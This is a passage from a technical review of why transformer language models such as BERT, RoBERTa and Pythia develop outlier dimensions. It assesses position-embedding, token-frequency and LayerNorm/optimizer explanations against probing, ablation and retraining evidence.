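Luo and colleagues trace the outlier dimensions to the position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the input. Their best evidence is that the same dimensions have extreme values in both the position embeddings and the model's token representations. They also retrained RoBERTa without position embeddings and found no outliers, but that model barely learned anything, so the result doesn't show that position embeddings cause outliers. Even if the extreme values began in the position embeddings, they may carry almost no information about a token's position.

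### The same dimensions in the position table

A model's position embeddings form a table, with one row of 768 numbers for each position. In BERT-base-cased, dimension 557 has the smallest value in the first row, as it does in nearly all hidden vectors. The other rows don't have this extreme value. In RoBERTa-base, dimensions 77 and 588 are extreme from the fourth row onwards. In the first version of Luo's paper, the pattern starts at the third row, and dimension 588 has the largest value in 99.8 percent of the rows from there to the end.

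If the position table and the hidden vectors were unrelated, BERT's two minima would fall on the same dimension with a probability of only about 1 in 768. They are almost certainly linked, but the match doesn't show where the extreme value started, because training adjusts the position table and all the layers above it together. The value could have started in the table and moved up through the residual connections. Or the higher layers could have come to depend on dimension 557, and training then produced the extreme value in the table.

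The models also differ in which tokens get an extreme value from the table. In BERT, only the first token, [CLS], gets one. In RoBERTa, nearly every token does, because the model's code does not use the first two rows for real tokens, so the fourth row belongs to the second token of a text. Dimension 588 might help RoBERTa distinguish the first token from the rest, but it would be little help in distinguishing the tenth from the twentieth if both rows have about the same value there.

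### How one row could affect every token

Only the first row of BERT's position embedding table has an extreme value at dimension 557, yet almost every token's hidden vector has one there. Luo and colleagues attribute this to LayerNorm, whose learned parameters are the same for all tokens. In the LayerNorm after the attention sublayer, dimension 557 has one of the six largest scaling factors in each of the first ten layers, and the largest in each of the first three.

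The explanation changed between versions. In the first, Luo proposed that normalization erases position information and that LayerNorm uses the scaling factor to restore it. Since all tokens share the factor, they would all receive the first position's information. The published version adds the bias to the explanation, along with the claim that residual connections carry the extreme value to higher layers. It also adds the retraining experiment.

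The bias matters because a scaling factor alone can't spread the extreme value from [CLS] to the other tokens. Suppose that after normalization, dimension 557 is −8 for [CLS] and between −0.5 and 0.5 for the other tokens. A scaling factor of 2 turns these into −16 and values between −1 and 1, so the other tokens are still ordinary. A bias of −5 then moves them to between −6 and −4, which makes every token extreme. But the bias adds the same amount whatever the input is, so once training has set it, the other tokens can be extreme without the position table.

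Extreme values could also spread from [CLS] to other tokens through attention, since every token in BERT can attend to [CLS]. One could test this by blocking attention to [CLS] in the first layer and checking whether the other tokens still develop extreme values.

Residual connections can be only part of the explanation. In BERT-large, Luo and colleagues found the outlier at dimension 896 in layers 1 to 10, at 678 in layers 10 to 17, at 122 in layers 16 to 19 and at 928 in layers 19 to 23. Residual connections cannot move a value from dimension 896 to 678. In RoBERTa-large, dimension 673 is extreme from the first layer to the twenty-third, which fits their account well, but dimension 631 becomes extreme only at layer 15.

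BERT-base-uncased raises a similar difficulty. According to the parameters that Kovaleva and colleagues published, the bias of dimension 308 is −1.33 in the final LayerNorm of layer 1, rises to 0.96 in layer 8, and falls to −0.67 in layer 11. In the first three layers, the dimension's scaling factor is less than half the average, so these LayerNorms shrink its incoming value and then add the bias. The result looks more like a value set anew by each layer than one carried up from the input.

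### The position probe

To test whether the outliers are related to position, Luo trained a separate linear probe for each layer to predict a token's position in its sentence from its hidden vector. Each probe chose among 300 positions and had no bias term. Luo used 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a film-review dataset, for training and another 1,000 for testing. The probes did better on lower layers than on higher ones, and RoBERTa's higher layers kept more information about position than BERT's.

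He then measured how much each dimension contributed to a prediction. An earlier method had ranked dimensions by the size of the probe's weights, but a large weight does little if the value it multiplies is close to zero. Luo therefore used the absolute product of weight and value:

$$c_i=|w_i\,v_i|$$

In BERT, dimension 557 contributed more to predicting the first position than to predicting any other, in every layer except 5 and 6. In nine of the layers, it contributed more to that prediction than any of the other 767 dimensions in 88 to 93 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent in layer 1 and 58 percent in layer 6. In RoBERTa, dimensions 77 and 588 mattered most for the first two positions, though the effect varied in strength by layer. This fits the idea that these dimensions separate the start of a text from everything after it.

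### Would the score favour an outlier anyway?

The contribution score can be inflated for an outlier dimension whatever the probe predicts. The size of the dimension's values is only a modest problem by itself, because a fully trained probe could offset values ten times as large with a weight ten times smaller, leaving the product unchanged. But a probe's starting weights don't depend on the size of the values, so a large dimension tends to keep some advantage in a briefly trained probe. Luo stopped training after ten passes through the data.

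The bigger problem is the outlier's mean. A linear probe without a bias term computes a score for each answer $k$,

$$z_k=\sum_i w_{k,i}\,v_i$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. If dimension $j$ has nearly the same value $b$ for every token, its term $w_{k,j}\,b$ is nearly the same for every token too. The dimension then acts as the missing bias term. A probe needs such a term whenever some answers are more common than others, because it must start by favouring the common ones.

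Suppose that a label has nothing to do with the hidden vectors, and that 80 percent of tokens have label A and 20 percent have label B. The best a probe can do is give every token an 80 percent chance of A, which requires a constant gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, between the two scores. Ordinary dimensions that average zero can't supply a constant. An outlier fixed at −10 can, with weights of −0.069 for A and 0.069 for B, which add 0.69 to A's score and subtract 0.69 from B's. The outlier would then appear to be the most important dimension for the label, even though it holds no information about it.

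The position labels are very uneven. Every input has a first token, but few film-review sentences have a fiftieth, and most of the 300 labels are rare or never occur. So the finding that dimension 557 is usually the largest contributor is weak evidence that it encodes position. Luo and colleagues also report that the outliers have low variance, which means they can carry little information about position but are well suited to act as a bias term.

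Comparing positions for a single dimension is fairer, because the dimension's usual size is then the same on both sides of the comparison. The uneven labels can't easily explain why dimension 557 contributes more to the first position than to the second, since almost every input also has a second token. The probe probably detected something about the first token, but that token is always [CLS], so the probe could have learned to recognize either the position or the token. Moving [CLS] to another place in the input would separate the two.

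Neither version of the paper reports results for a control label. One simple control would be to shuffle the position labels among the tokens, which keeps the label frequencies but removes any connection with the vectors, and then retrain the probe. If dimension 557 still ranked first, the ranking would not be evidence that it encodes position. This is a concern because the Lasso regressions in the study by Puccetti and colleagues also kept selecting an outlier dimension for very different properties. Giving the probe a bias term and subtracting each dimension's mean before computing the score would remove most of the problem.

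### Retraining without position embeddings

In the most direct test of this view, Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on English Wikipedia for 200,000 steps, one with position embeddings and one without, and kept all other settings the same. Dimension 81 had the largest value in 82.56 percent of the hidden vectors in the model with position embeddings, but no such outlier appeared in the other model. The researchers concluded that the outliers depend on position information.

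However, the model without position embeddings hardly learned its task. Its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the model with them. This means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.3 percent, while the other model gave it about 23 percent. Attention treats its input as an unordered collection, so without position embeddings RoBERTa has to guess a hidden word from the other words without knowing their order.

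Removing the position embeddings also removed nearly everything else that successful training produces, and a model that fails to train might not develop outliers, whatever their cause. The timing of their appearance makes this a serious possibility. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium model, the LayerNorm parameters began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. Puccetti and colleagues point out that both events coincided with the end of warm-up, the early phase of training in which the learning rate rises, so the cause of the divergence is uncertain too. But a model that never gets past this early stage is poor evidence of what position embeddings do.

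Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found the same failure in a larger model. They trained versions of RoBERTa-large on short passages of 128 tokens. Perplexity was 147.18 without any position information and 4.06 with learned position embeddings. Models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, did almost as well without position embeddings. One with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.10 without them and 13.05 with them.

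The difference comes from attention. In a next-word model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so Haviv and colleagues think the model can estimate a token's position from the number of tokens before it. Their probes could recover positions from the hidden vectors after about four layers, although the input contained no information about position.

A much fairer experiment would be to train next-word models with and without position embeddings and look for outliers in both. If the model without position embeddings worked just as well but had no outliers, that would be strong evidence that the embeddings cause them. If the outliers remained, a learned position table would not be necessary for them in such models, though position information that the model infers might still contribute. Masked language models that receive position information without a learned table would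 also be a good comparison.

Another test, which needs little compute and no new kind of model, is to check whether a normally trained RoBERTa has an outlier early in training, when its perplexity is 354. If it does, poor performance doesn't explain why the model without position embeddings had none. If it doesn't, the two models don't differ at equal perplexity, and the retraining result is much weaker evidence that outliers come from position embeddings.

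### Zeroing the input embeddings

Kovaleva and colleagues concluded instead that the input layer is not responsible for the outliers. They found abnormally large values at the outlier dimensions in the vectors of up to 95 percent of tokens from Wikipedia text. The values stayed abnormally large after they set selected weights to zero in all three input embeddings (token, segment and position) and in the LayerNorm that follows them. In preliminary tests, disabling input embedding weights also did not noticeably harm the model's performance.

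They describe this as a brief experiment and don't report how much the outlier values changed. They also used the uncased BERT, whereas Luo traced the outlier of the cased model. Still, a related result of theirs supports the same conclusion. Zeroing the outlier dimensions in only the first layer had little or no effect on the loss, but the damage grew as they zeroed them in more layers. If higher layers only passed on an extreme value from below, removing it in the first layer should have done about as much damage as removing it everywhere.

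The two experiments, however, address slightly different questions. Removing position embeddings before training gives evidence about how outliers develop, while zeroing input weights in a finished model gives evidence about what maintains the extreme values afterwards. Both results can hold if the pattern starts in the position embeddings and LayerNorm learns to produce it during training, after which the embeddings are no longer needed. At least for the uncased model, the zeroing result does rule out the idea that the finished network simply passes the embeddings' extreme values from layer to layer.

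### Multilingual BERT

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, concluded that position embeddings cannot be responsible for outliers. Multilingual BERT has position embeddings and is trained in much the same way as English BERT, but when they averaged 10,000 of its last-layer vectors, they found no major outlier in any of the six languages they tested. In English BERT, one dimension accounted for 38.5 percent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens, while the largest share in multilingual BERT was 4.1 percent.

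The result suggests that position embeddings alone are not enough to produce an outlier in the last layer, but they could still be one of several causes. The last layer is also a poor place to look for outliers, because Luo and colleagues found none in the final layer of BERT-large either, even though the layers below it have several. Multilingual BERT seems to have outlier dimensions too. Kovaleva and colleagues found three from its LayerNorm parameters, although these don't show up in its last-layer averages.

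Training on many languages doesn't prevent visible outliers. Rajaee and Pilehvar also found outliers in XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and these were even larger than RoBERTa's. A single dimension accounted for about 90 percent of the average similarity in most of the languages. Rajaee and Pilehvar didn't explain why the two multilingual models differ.

### Which came first

Puccetti and colleagues suggest that position embeddings and LayerNorm may both play a role, with position embeddings expected to matter more in early layers. They found that removing dimension 381 in BERT or 588 in RoBERTa does most harm in layers 4 to 6, while removing 308 in BERT or 77 in RoBERTa does most harm in layers 10 and 11. This is weak support for two separate causes, because the layer in which the model depends most on a dimension need not be the layer in which its extreme value arose. Luo also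 traced both of RoBERTa's outliers to the position table. Timkey and van Schijndel's later work links some rogue dimensions to position 0 and to full stops, but it also leaves open whether the position or the kind of token matters.

Saved copies of a model from different stages of training could help show whether the extreme values start in the position embeddings. Kovaleva and colleagues saved their BERT-medium every 2,000 steps and tracked its LayerNorm parameters, but did not report on its position table. Google has also released copies of retrained BERT-base models, saved every 20,000 steps early in training. In one of these models, removing dimension 218 begins to hurt accuracy after about 80,000 steps. If dimension 218 became extreme in the position table well before it did in LayerNorm, that would support Luo's account, and the reverse order would count against it.

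## The view that they record how common a token is

In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues proposed that outlier dimensions arise because some words are far more common than others in a model's training text. In BERT, the outlier values correlate with how common a token is, at least in some layers. The evidence that frequency causes the outliers is weaker, because it depends mainly on one model trained on heavily corrupted text. Later work on newer models found a clearer role for frequency near the output, where some outlier dimensions make the model more likely to predict common words, whatever the input.

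### Why training could produce a frequency signal

A few tokens make up a large part of most text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia account for 23 to 25 percent of the total, and the next 90 for another 16 to 20 percent. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare. Without information about the context, a model predicts best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

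A dimension with a large constant value makes it easy to give common tokens higher scores. The model computes each token's score, or logit, by multiplying the final hidden vector with that token's row of an output matrix, then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of the text and another word 0.0005 percent, a ratio of 10,000. To match these frequencies, their logits must differ by ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If one dimension is 10 for every input, output weights that differ by only 0.92 can produce this gap, whereas a dimension of 0.1 would need weights that differ by 92. An outlier dimension could thus act as a bias term for word frequency, much as it could for position labels in Luo's probe.

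Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, described how training could create such an arrangement. In the models they studied, as in BERT, one table of word embeddings represents the input words and also serves as the output matrix. A basic training step changes the output embedding $w_v$ of every word $v$ by

$$\Delta w_v=\eta\,(t_v-p_v)\,h$$

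where $h$ is the final hidden vector, $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to the word, $t_v$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The correct word's embedding moves towards $h$, and every other embedding moves away from it. A rare word is almost never correct, so its embedding moves away from nearly every hidden vector.

If the hidden vectors point in all directions, these movements largely cancel out. But suppose the hidden vectors are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). A rare word with the embedding (−k, 0) gets a logit of −3k from all three, so training can keep lowering its probability by increasing k. Gao and colleagues proved that a direction that lowers the logit for every hidden vector exists exactly when the smallest convex region containing those vectors does not contain the origin, and they argued that LayerNorm makes this likely. The embeddings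 of rare words then move in the same direction and end up close together. An outlier dimension with the same sign for every token would meet the condition.

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, traced the pattern to the same updates but described it as a drift that nearly all embeddings share and that a simple transformation can undo. Neither account explains why extreme values occur in only one or two dimensions, because a shared direction could just as well be spread over all 768.

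Two other findings limit how much rare words can explain. According to *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), models that take characters or bytes as input seem to be even more anisotropic than models that take words, although a vocabulary of bytes has no long tail of rare words. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) tracked embeddings during training. In Pythia, a family of next-word models, the embeddings of common tokens stayed in a tighter region than those of rare tokens. The trend was much weaker in EuroBERT, whose training resembles BERT's, so an effect of frequency in next-word models may not carry over to BERT.

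### Token frequency and the values of 308 and 381

Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia articles and recorded the values of dimensions 308 and 381 for every token in every layer. They correlated these values with how often each token occurs in a collection of books and Wikipedia text similar to BERT's training data. Both outlier dimensions correlated with frequency much more strongly than random dimensions did, with a peak of about 0.5. At that peak, a linear relation with frequency would account for about a quarter of the variance. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the peak fell to about 0.3.

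The two dimensions follow different patterns across the layers. For 381, the correlation is close to zero in the first and last layers and highest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also does the most harm. For 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and weak in the final ones, even though removing the dimension raises the loss most there. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that there are two kinds of outlier.

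Only dimension 381 fits the frequency view well. If BERT depended on dimension 308 because it records how common a token is, removing it should do the most harm in the early layers, where its value tracks frequency most closely. Removing it instead does the most harm in the late layers. The value of 308 in the early layers may still reflect frequency, but the model's dependence on it in the late layers must have another cause.

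RoBERTa shows a similar split, though the match is looser. Its dimension 588 resembles BERT's 381, and its 77 resembles BERT's 308. Puccetti and colleagues say in their main text that 588 is most disruptive in layers 4 to 6, but their appendix indicates layers 2 to 4 and layer 10. Both dimensions also depart from the pattern in layer 4.

Common tokens also differ from rare ones in other ways. Many are punctuation marks or short grammatical words, and BERT's special tokens are common and also have fixed places in the input. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the analysis without the special tokens and found the same overall trend. They did not separate frequency from part of speech or word length, and they acknowledge that other variables could explain the correlation.

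Puccetti and colleagues used Pearson's correlation and do not mention taking logarithms of the frequencies, so a few very common tokens could dominate the result. Suppose four tokens have frequencies of 5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent, and a dimension is 2 for the first and 1 for the others. The correlation is above 0.99, even though the dimension has the same value for a token with a frequency of 0.1 percent and one a hundred times rarer. A correlation of 0.5 may therefore mean that dimension 381 marks a handful of very common tokens, without recording frequency across the vocabulary. A rank correlation would help to distinguish these possibilities.

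### Predictions and attention without the outliers

Puccetti and colleagues also examined which tokens BERT predicts after they zero both outliers. They hid tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared how often they hid each token with how often the model predicted it. Without the outliers, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare tokens less often. RoBERTa behaved similarly, and it overpredicted its end-of-sequence marker by an especially large margin. Zeroing dimension 381 alone changed the parts of speech of BERT's predictions much more than zeroing 308 alone.

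This shift doesn't show that the outliers store information about rare words. Many kinds of damage could cause it, because common words are the best guess when a model can no longer use the context. Antverg and Belinkov's ablations in multilingual BERT had the same effect.

The outliers also affect attention. Each layer of BERT-base has twelve attention heads, each with its own table of weights. A row shows how one token divides its attention, and a column shows how much attention one token receives. In many heads, a few columns have high weights because most tokens attend to the same special token or punctuation mark. Researchers call this the vertical pattern.

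Puccetti and colleagues plotted the attention weights of the twelve heads in layer 10 for an MNLI example about the ancient Egyptian city of Thebes. When they zeroed the outliers, the vertical bars in the plots vanished. Diagonal patterns looked stronger, but only because the weights in each row must add up to 1, so the remaining weights grow when a large one disappears.

One example could be unusual, so they also measured the average attention that each token receives in 1,500 passages and correlated it with the token's value at each outlier dimension. The correlations were about zero for random dimensions and much higher for the outliers. For dimension 308, the correlation was high from the early layers on and fell towards the end, while for 381 it rose around layers 4 and 5 and vanished in the last layer. This resembles the pattern for token frequency. When they excluded special tokens,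 the results varied more between attention heads, but the relationship remained.

The arithmetic of attention suggests how an outlier could produce a vertical bar. The score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ is the product of a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$. The key is a weighted sum over the dimensions of token $j$'s hidden vector $x_j$, so dimension $d$ contributes

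$$x_{j,d}\,(q_i\cdot w_d)$$

where $w_d$ is the row of key weights for that dimension. If $q_i\cdot w_d$ is about the same for every token $i$, then a large $x_{j,d}$ raises the attention that token $j$ receives from all of them. For example, suppose that this product is 0.5, and that the outlier dimension is 8 for [SEP] and 2 for other tokens. The dimension then adds 4 to the score of [SEP] and 1 to the other scores. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so the difference of 3 gives [SEP] about 20 times as much attention as an otherwise equal token.

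Puccetti and colleagues suggest that removing the outliers hurts BERT because the model can no longer attend to the special tokens properly. They call this a hypothesis that needs further work. One could test it by restoring the original attention weights in a model without outliers and measuring how much of its accuracy returns. Even if the explanation is right, token frequency may matter little. [SEP] is very common, but it also marks boundaries, and either property could lead a model to attend to it.

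### Three models trained on altered text

To find out whether frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text:

- The baseline had a [SEP] token after each sentence and at the end of each sequence, which makes [SEP] very common.
- The second had only one [SEP] token per sequence of 256 tokens, which cuts the number of [SEP] tokens roughly tenfold.
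- The third kept [SEP] after each sentence but replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. A token counted as common if it made up more than a thousandth of a percent of the training text.

They then fine-tuned each model on MNLI and removed its outlier dimensions one at a time.

| Training text | Accuracy of full model | After removing the most damaging dimension | After removing the other |
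|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent [SEP] | 79.6 | 66.9 (dimension 378) | 78.8 (dimension 281) |
| Rare [SEP] | 79.2 | 47.4 (dimension 378) | |
| Frequent [SEP], common tokens replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 (dimension 362) | 75.8 (dimension 353) |

Results from the third model support the frequency view. With a flatter distribution of tokens, disabling the worst outlier lowered performance by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 in the baseline.

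The second model is harder to reconcile with this view. If the high frequency of [SEP] helps to produce outliers, cutting it tenfold should weaken them, but removing outlier 378 lowered performance by 31.8 points, two and a half times as much as in the baseline. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model depended more on 378 because it had no second outlier. They may be right, but they did not report the effect of removing both 378 and 281 from the baseline. In BERT-base, removing two outliers does far more harm than removing either one, so the baseline might depend on its two outliers together as much as the second model depends on 378.

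The third model also differs from the baseline in more than token frequencies. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so those below the threshold can make up at most about 30 percent of the text. At least 70 percent could therefore be replaced, and replacing half of that turns more than a third of the text into random words. This destroys much of the grammar and meaning along with the frequency distribution. Puccetti and colleagues note that the model with the weakest outliers was also the worst model, which could account for part of the result.

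A fourth model could separate the two effects if it were trained on text with just as many random replacements, but drawn in proportion to their normal frequency so that common words stay common. If its outliers were as weak as the third model's, the cause would be the corruption. If they were as strong as the baseline's, the case for frequency would be much better. The test would also need several runs of each model and more than one threshold for common tokens, since Puccetti and colleagues trained only one model per condition and tried only one threshold.

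Their title calls outliers "driven by frequency", which is a stronger claim than these experiments support. The abstract and conclusion describe a link with frequency and suggest the skewed distribution as the source, and the limitations section says that the correlation alone cannot establish this. They also found no outliers in protein and audio models, which have very small vocabularies, but these models differ from BERT in many other ways.

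### Outlier dimensions in eight newer models

Macocco and colleagues looked for a frequency effect in the models' predictions. They studied eight decoders (next-word models like GPT-2) with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each as input, and the models predicted the first token of the word that came next.

They searched only the last layer, whose values the output matrix multiplies to give the logits. They ranked the absolute values of all dimensions over all passages and called the top 1 percent extreme. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was extreme, which means it was extreme for at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among its 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. In Pythia, most of them were not outliers in earlier layers, so they are a different phenomenon from BERT's dimensions 308 and 381, which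 are extreme through most of the network.

Macocco and colleagues then set the outliers to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct, how many different tokens it predicted, and how its predictions related to token frequency. For the last measure, they plotted how often the model predicted each token against how often the token occurs, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. A slope above 1 means that the model predicts common tokens disproportionately often. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the full model and the second is for the model without outliers.

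| Model | Outliers | Accuracy (%) | Different tokens predicted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 / 34.3 | 7,504 / 11,116 | 1.35 / 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 / 41.9 | 6,334 / 7,098 | 1.23 / 1.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 / 41.8 | 8,034 / 12,030 | 1.26 / 0.86 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 / 41.0 | 8,317 / 13,320 | 1.24 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9 / 32.2 | 8,171 / 11,233 | 1.22 / 0.95 |
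| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 / 42.5 | 7,911 / 9,026 | 1.34 / 1.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4 / 48.0 | 8,229 / 8,539 | 1.30 / 1.26 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 / 30.2 | 8,029 / 1,821 | 1.27 / 1.72 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points, made predictions more varied and reduced the excess of common words. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7 percent of the time. With only random dimensions, accuracy was below 0.1 percent.

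The output matrix explains how this works. A token's logit is a sum over dimensions, so one can split it into the part that comes from the outliers $O$ and the part that comes from all the rest:

$$\text{logit}_t=\sum_{i\in O}c_i\,u_{t,i}+\sum_{i\notin O}c_i\,u_{t,i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of dimension $i$ in the last layer and $u_{t,i}$ is the weight of token $t$ for that dimension. When Pythia predicts a word such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

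The outliers favour "the" even when another word is correct. When Pythia predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and much less to that of "States". "States" has the higher logit overall because the other dimensions favour it by a larger amount. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant term, while the other dimensions adapt the prediction to the context. The outliers' large values seem to come partly from fixed weights. For example, 20 of the 39 unusually large biases in Pythia's final LayerNorm belong to outlier dimensions.

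This is much better evidence of what the dimensions do than the correlations in BERT, because the researchers changed the dimensions, saw the predicted effect and could trace the arithmetic to the output. But the finding doesn't hold for every model. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits of the words they favour add up to almost nothing, and removing the outliers has little effect. Stable LM depends heavily on its outliers, but they do not favour common words.

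Models also do not need outliers to learn which words are common. After 500 training steps, Pythia had only one outlier, and removing it had no effect on accuracy, yet the model already predicted words such as "the", "that" and "and" far too often. More outliers appeared after 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Removing them lowered accuracy by less than half a point at that stage and by almost nine points at the end of training. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that smaller Pythia models encode word frequencies along a single direction of the output matrix within a few hundred steps. So in Pythia at least, outliers seem to take over a task that the model had already learned to do in another way.

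Other parts of a decoder also adjust predictions for frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified units in the last feed-forward sublayer that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Macocco and colleagues suggest that these units and the outlier dimensions may be different aspects of one mechanism.

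### Why removal has opposite effects

Without its outliers, BERT predicts common words more often, while most of the decoders predict them less often without theirs. Macocco and colleagues point out this apparent contradiction and suggest that it may come from the different types of model and the different definitions of an outlier.

A formula from Liu and colleagues makes it easier to see how both results can be right. They split a decoder's final vector into a component along the frequency direction and a remainder that depends on the context. The probability of a word $w$ is then approximately

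$$p(w\mid\text{context})\;\propto\; f(w)^{\lambda}\,L(w)$$

where $f(w)$ is the word's frequency, $L(w)$ is how strongly the context supports it, and $\lambda$ is how much weight the model gives to frequency. Damage to $L$ makes common words more likely, while a lower $\lambda$ makes them less likely.

Suppose that "the" has a frequency of 5 percent and "ancient" has a frequency of 0.01 percent, and that $\lambda$ is 1. If the context supports "ancient" 1,000 times as strongly as "the", "ancient" scores 0.1 and "the" scores 0.05, so the model predicts "ancient". If damage to the model reduces that support to 100 times, the score of "ancient" drops to 0.01 and the model predicts "the". This would be BERT's situation. In another context, which supports "ancient" 200 times as strongly, the intact model predicts "the", by 0.05 to 0.02. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.5, the scores become 0.22 for "the"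 and 2 for "ancient", and the model predicts the rarer word. This would be the decoders' situation.

The two ablations fit this difference. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed BERT's outliers in all twelve layers, which disrupts attention and much of the later computation. Macocco and colleagues zeroed values only in the last layer, after the decoder had finished processing the context. Liu and colleagues also found that decoders rely more on frequency when the context is uninformative. In the small Llama model they tested, for example, $\lambda$ stayed high throughout a passage whose words had been shuffled, but fell quickly over the course of normal text. Because they studied only decoders, applying their formula to BERT is an analogy.

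For BERT to fall back on common words after the outliers are removed, it must still encode which words are common. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found a likely location for this information. BERT's prediction head, which comes after the twelve layers, passes the hidden vector through another dense layer and another LayerNorm, then multiplies the result by the word embeddings. The bias of this LayerNorm raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones.

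When Kobayashi and colleagues removed this bias from BERT-base, the model's average prediction moved further from the word frequencies of the training text, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them rising from 0.20 to 0.39. Removing BERT's separate output bias for each word raised the divergence only to 0.23. Before the head adds the LayerNorm bias, its vectors are almost at right angles to that bias, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors of this length. Most of the tendency to predict common words therefore seems to enter only at the end, when the head adds the LayerNorm bias.

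The 24 parameters that Puccetti and colleagues zeroed for each outlier all belong to the twelve layers, so zeroing them should have left the prediction head's push towards common words intact. In the decoders, the output matrix multiplies the last-layer values directly, so zeroing the outliers removes part of that push. In Pythia, the removed part includes some of the largest biases of the final LayerNorm, the kind of parameter that Kobayashi and colleagues studied in GPT-2. Most of the other decoders have no such bias, so their push must come from other weights.

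This explanation combines results from different models, and no one has tested it directly. Kobayashi and colleagues used cased BERT, while Puccetti and colleagues used uncased BERT. A simple test would be to remove dimensions 308 and 381 as before, along with the bias in the prediction head. If the explanation is right, the excess of common words in the predictions should shrink, though accuracy would not recover.

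The place of the ablation cannot be the whole explanation. Macocco and colleagues zeroed Stable LM's outliers only in the last layer, as in the other decoders, but the model then predicted far fewer different tokens and favoured common ones more, as BERT did. Its outliers may normally make common words less likely. Liu and colleagues found that $\lambda$ can become negative in Llama 3.1 70B when the context is informative, which means that the model suppresses common words. Splitting Stable LM's logits into the outliers' part and the rest, separately for common and rare words, would show whether its outliers do the same.

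## The view that they come from normalization and the optimizer

This view attributes outlier dimensions to how transformers are built and trained, whereas the position and frequency views attribute them to the text. LayerNorm gives every dimension its own scaling factor, and Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, scales the update of every parameter separately. The evidence for the optimizer's role is good. In next-word models, replacing Adam can nearly eliminate the outliers without making the model worse. LayerNorm's role is harder to establish because studies with seemingly contradictory results removed different parts of it, and most used models that apply it in a different place than BERT does.

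### How the parameters drift during training

At the start of training, every scaling factor is 1 and every bias is 0. Kovaleva and colleagues tracked how these values grew in a BERT-medium with eight layers and 512 dimensions, which they trained on a collection of books. The values began to drift after about 50,000 steps, as the loss started to fall, and continued to drift gradually. By the end, only dimension 417 had both a scaling factor and a bias more than three standard deviations from the mean. Tokens from a sample text also had extreme values in that dimension.

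Outliers form while the model is learning its task, but the timing doesn't show what causes them. The LayerNorm parameters might create the extreme values, or training might adjust the parameters to suit extreme values that other parts of the network already produce.

### Moving the scaling factor elsewhere

In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encountered the outliers while working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. They found LayerNorm outputs in BERT that reach about −60. Six bits allow 64 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest value. If the values run from −60 to 3, the levels are 1 apart, so 0.4 and −0.4 both become 0. A single extreme dimension can therefore erase most of the differences among the ordinary ones.

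In a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, they found that the scaling factors and the outputs of LayerNorm have extreme values at the same dimensions. Their example is dimension 308. They concluded that the scaling factor amplifies the outliers, and they removed it from LayerNorm by rewriting the output, where $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalized value:

$$\gamma_j\hat{x}_j+\beta_j=\gamma_j\left(\hat{x}_j+\frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}\right)$$

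The model now stores only the bracket at low precision and multiplies by $\gamma_j$ afterwards. LayerNorm's output goes to both the next sublayer and the residual connection, so $\gamma_j$ has to be applied in both places. In the next sublayer, this can be done by replacing each weight $W_{ij}$ with $W_{ij}\gamma_j$. The residual connection needs a separate multiplication. At full precision, the rewritten model computes the same function as the original.

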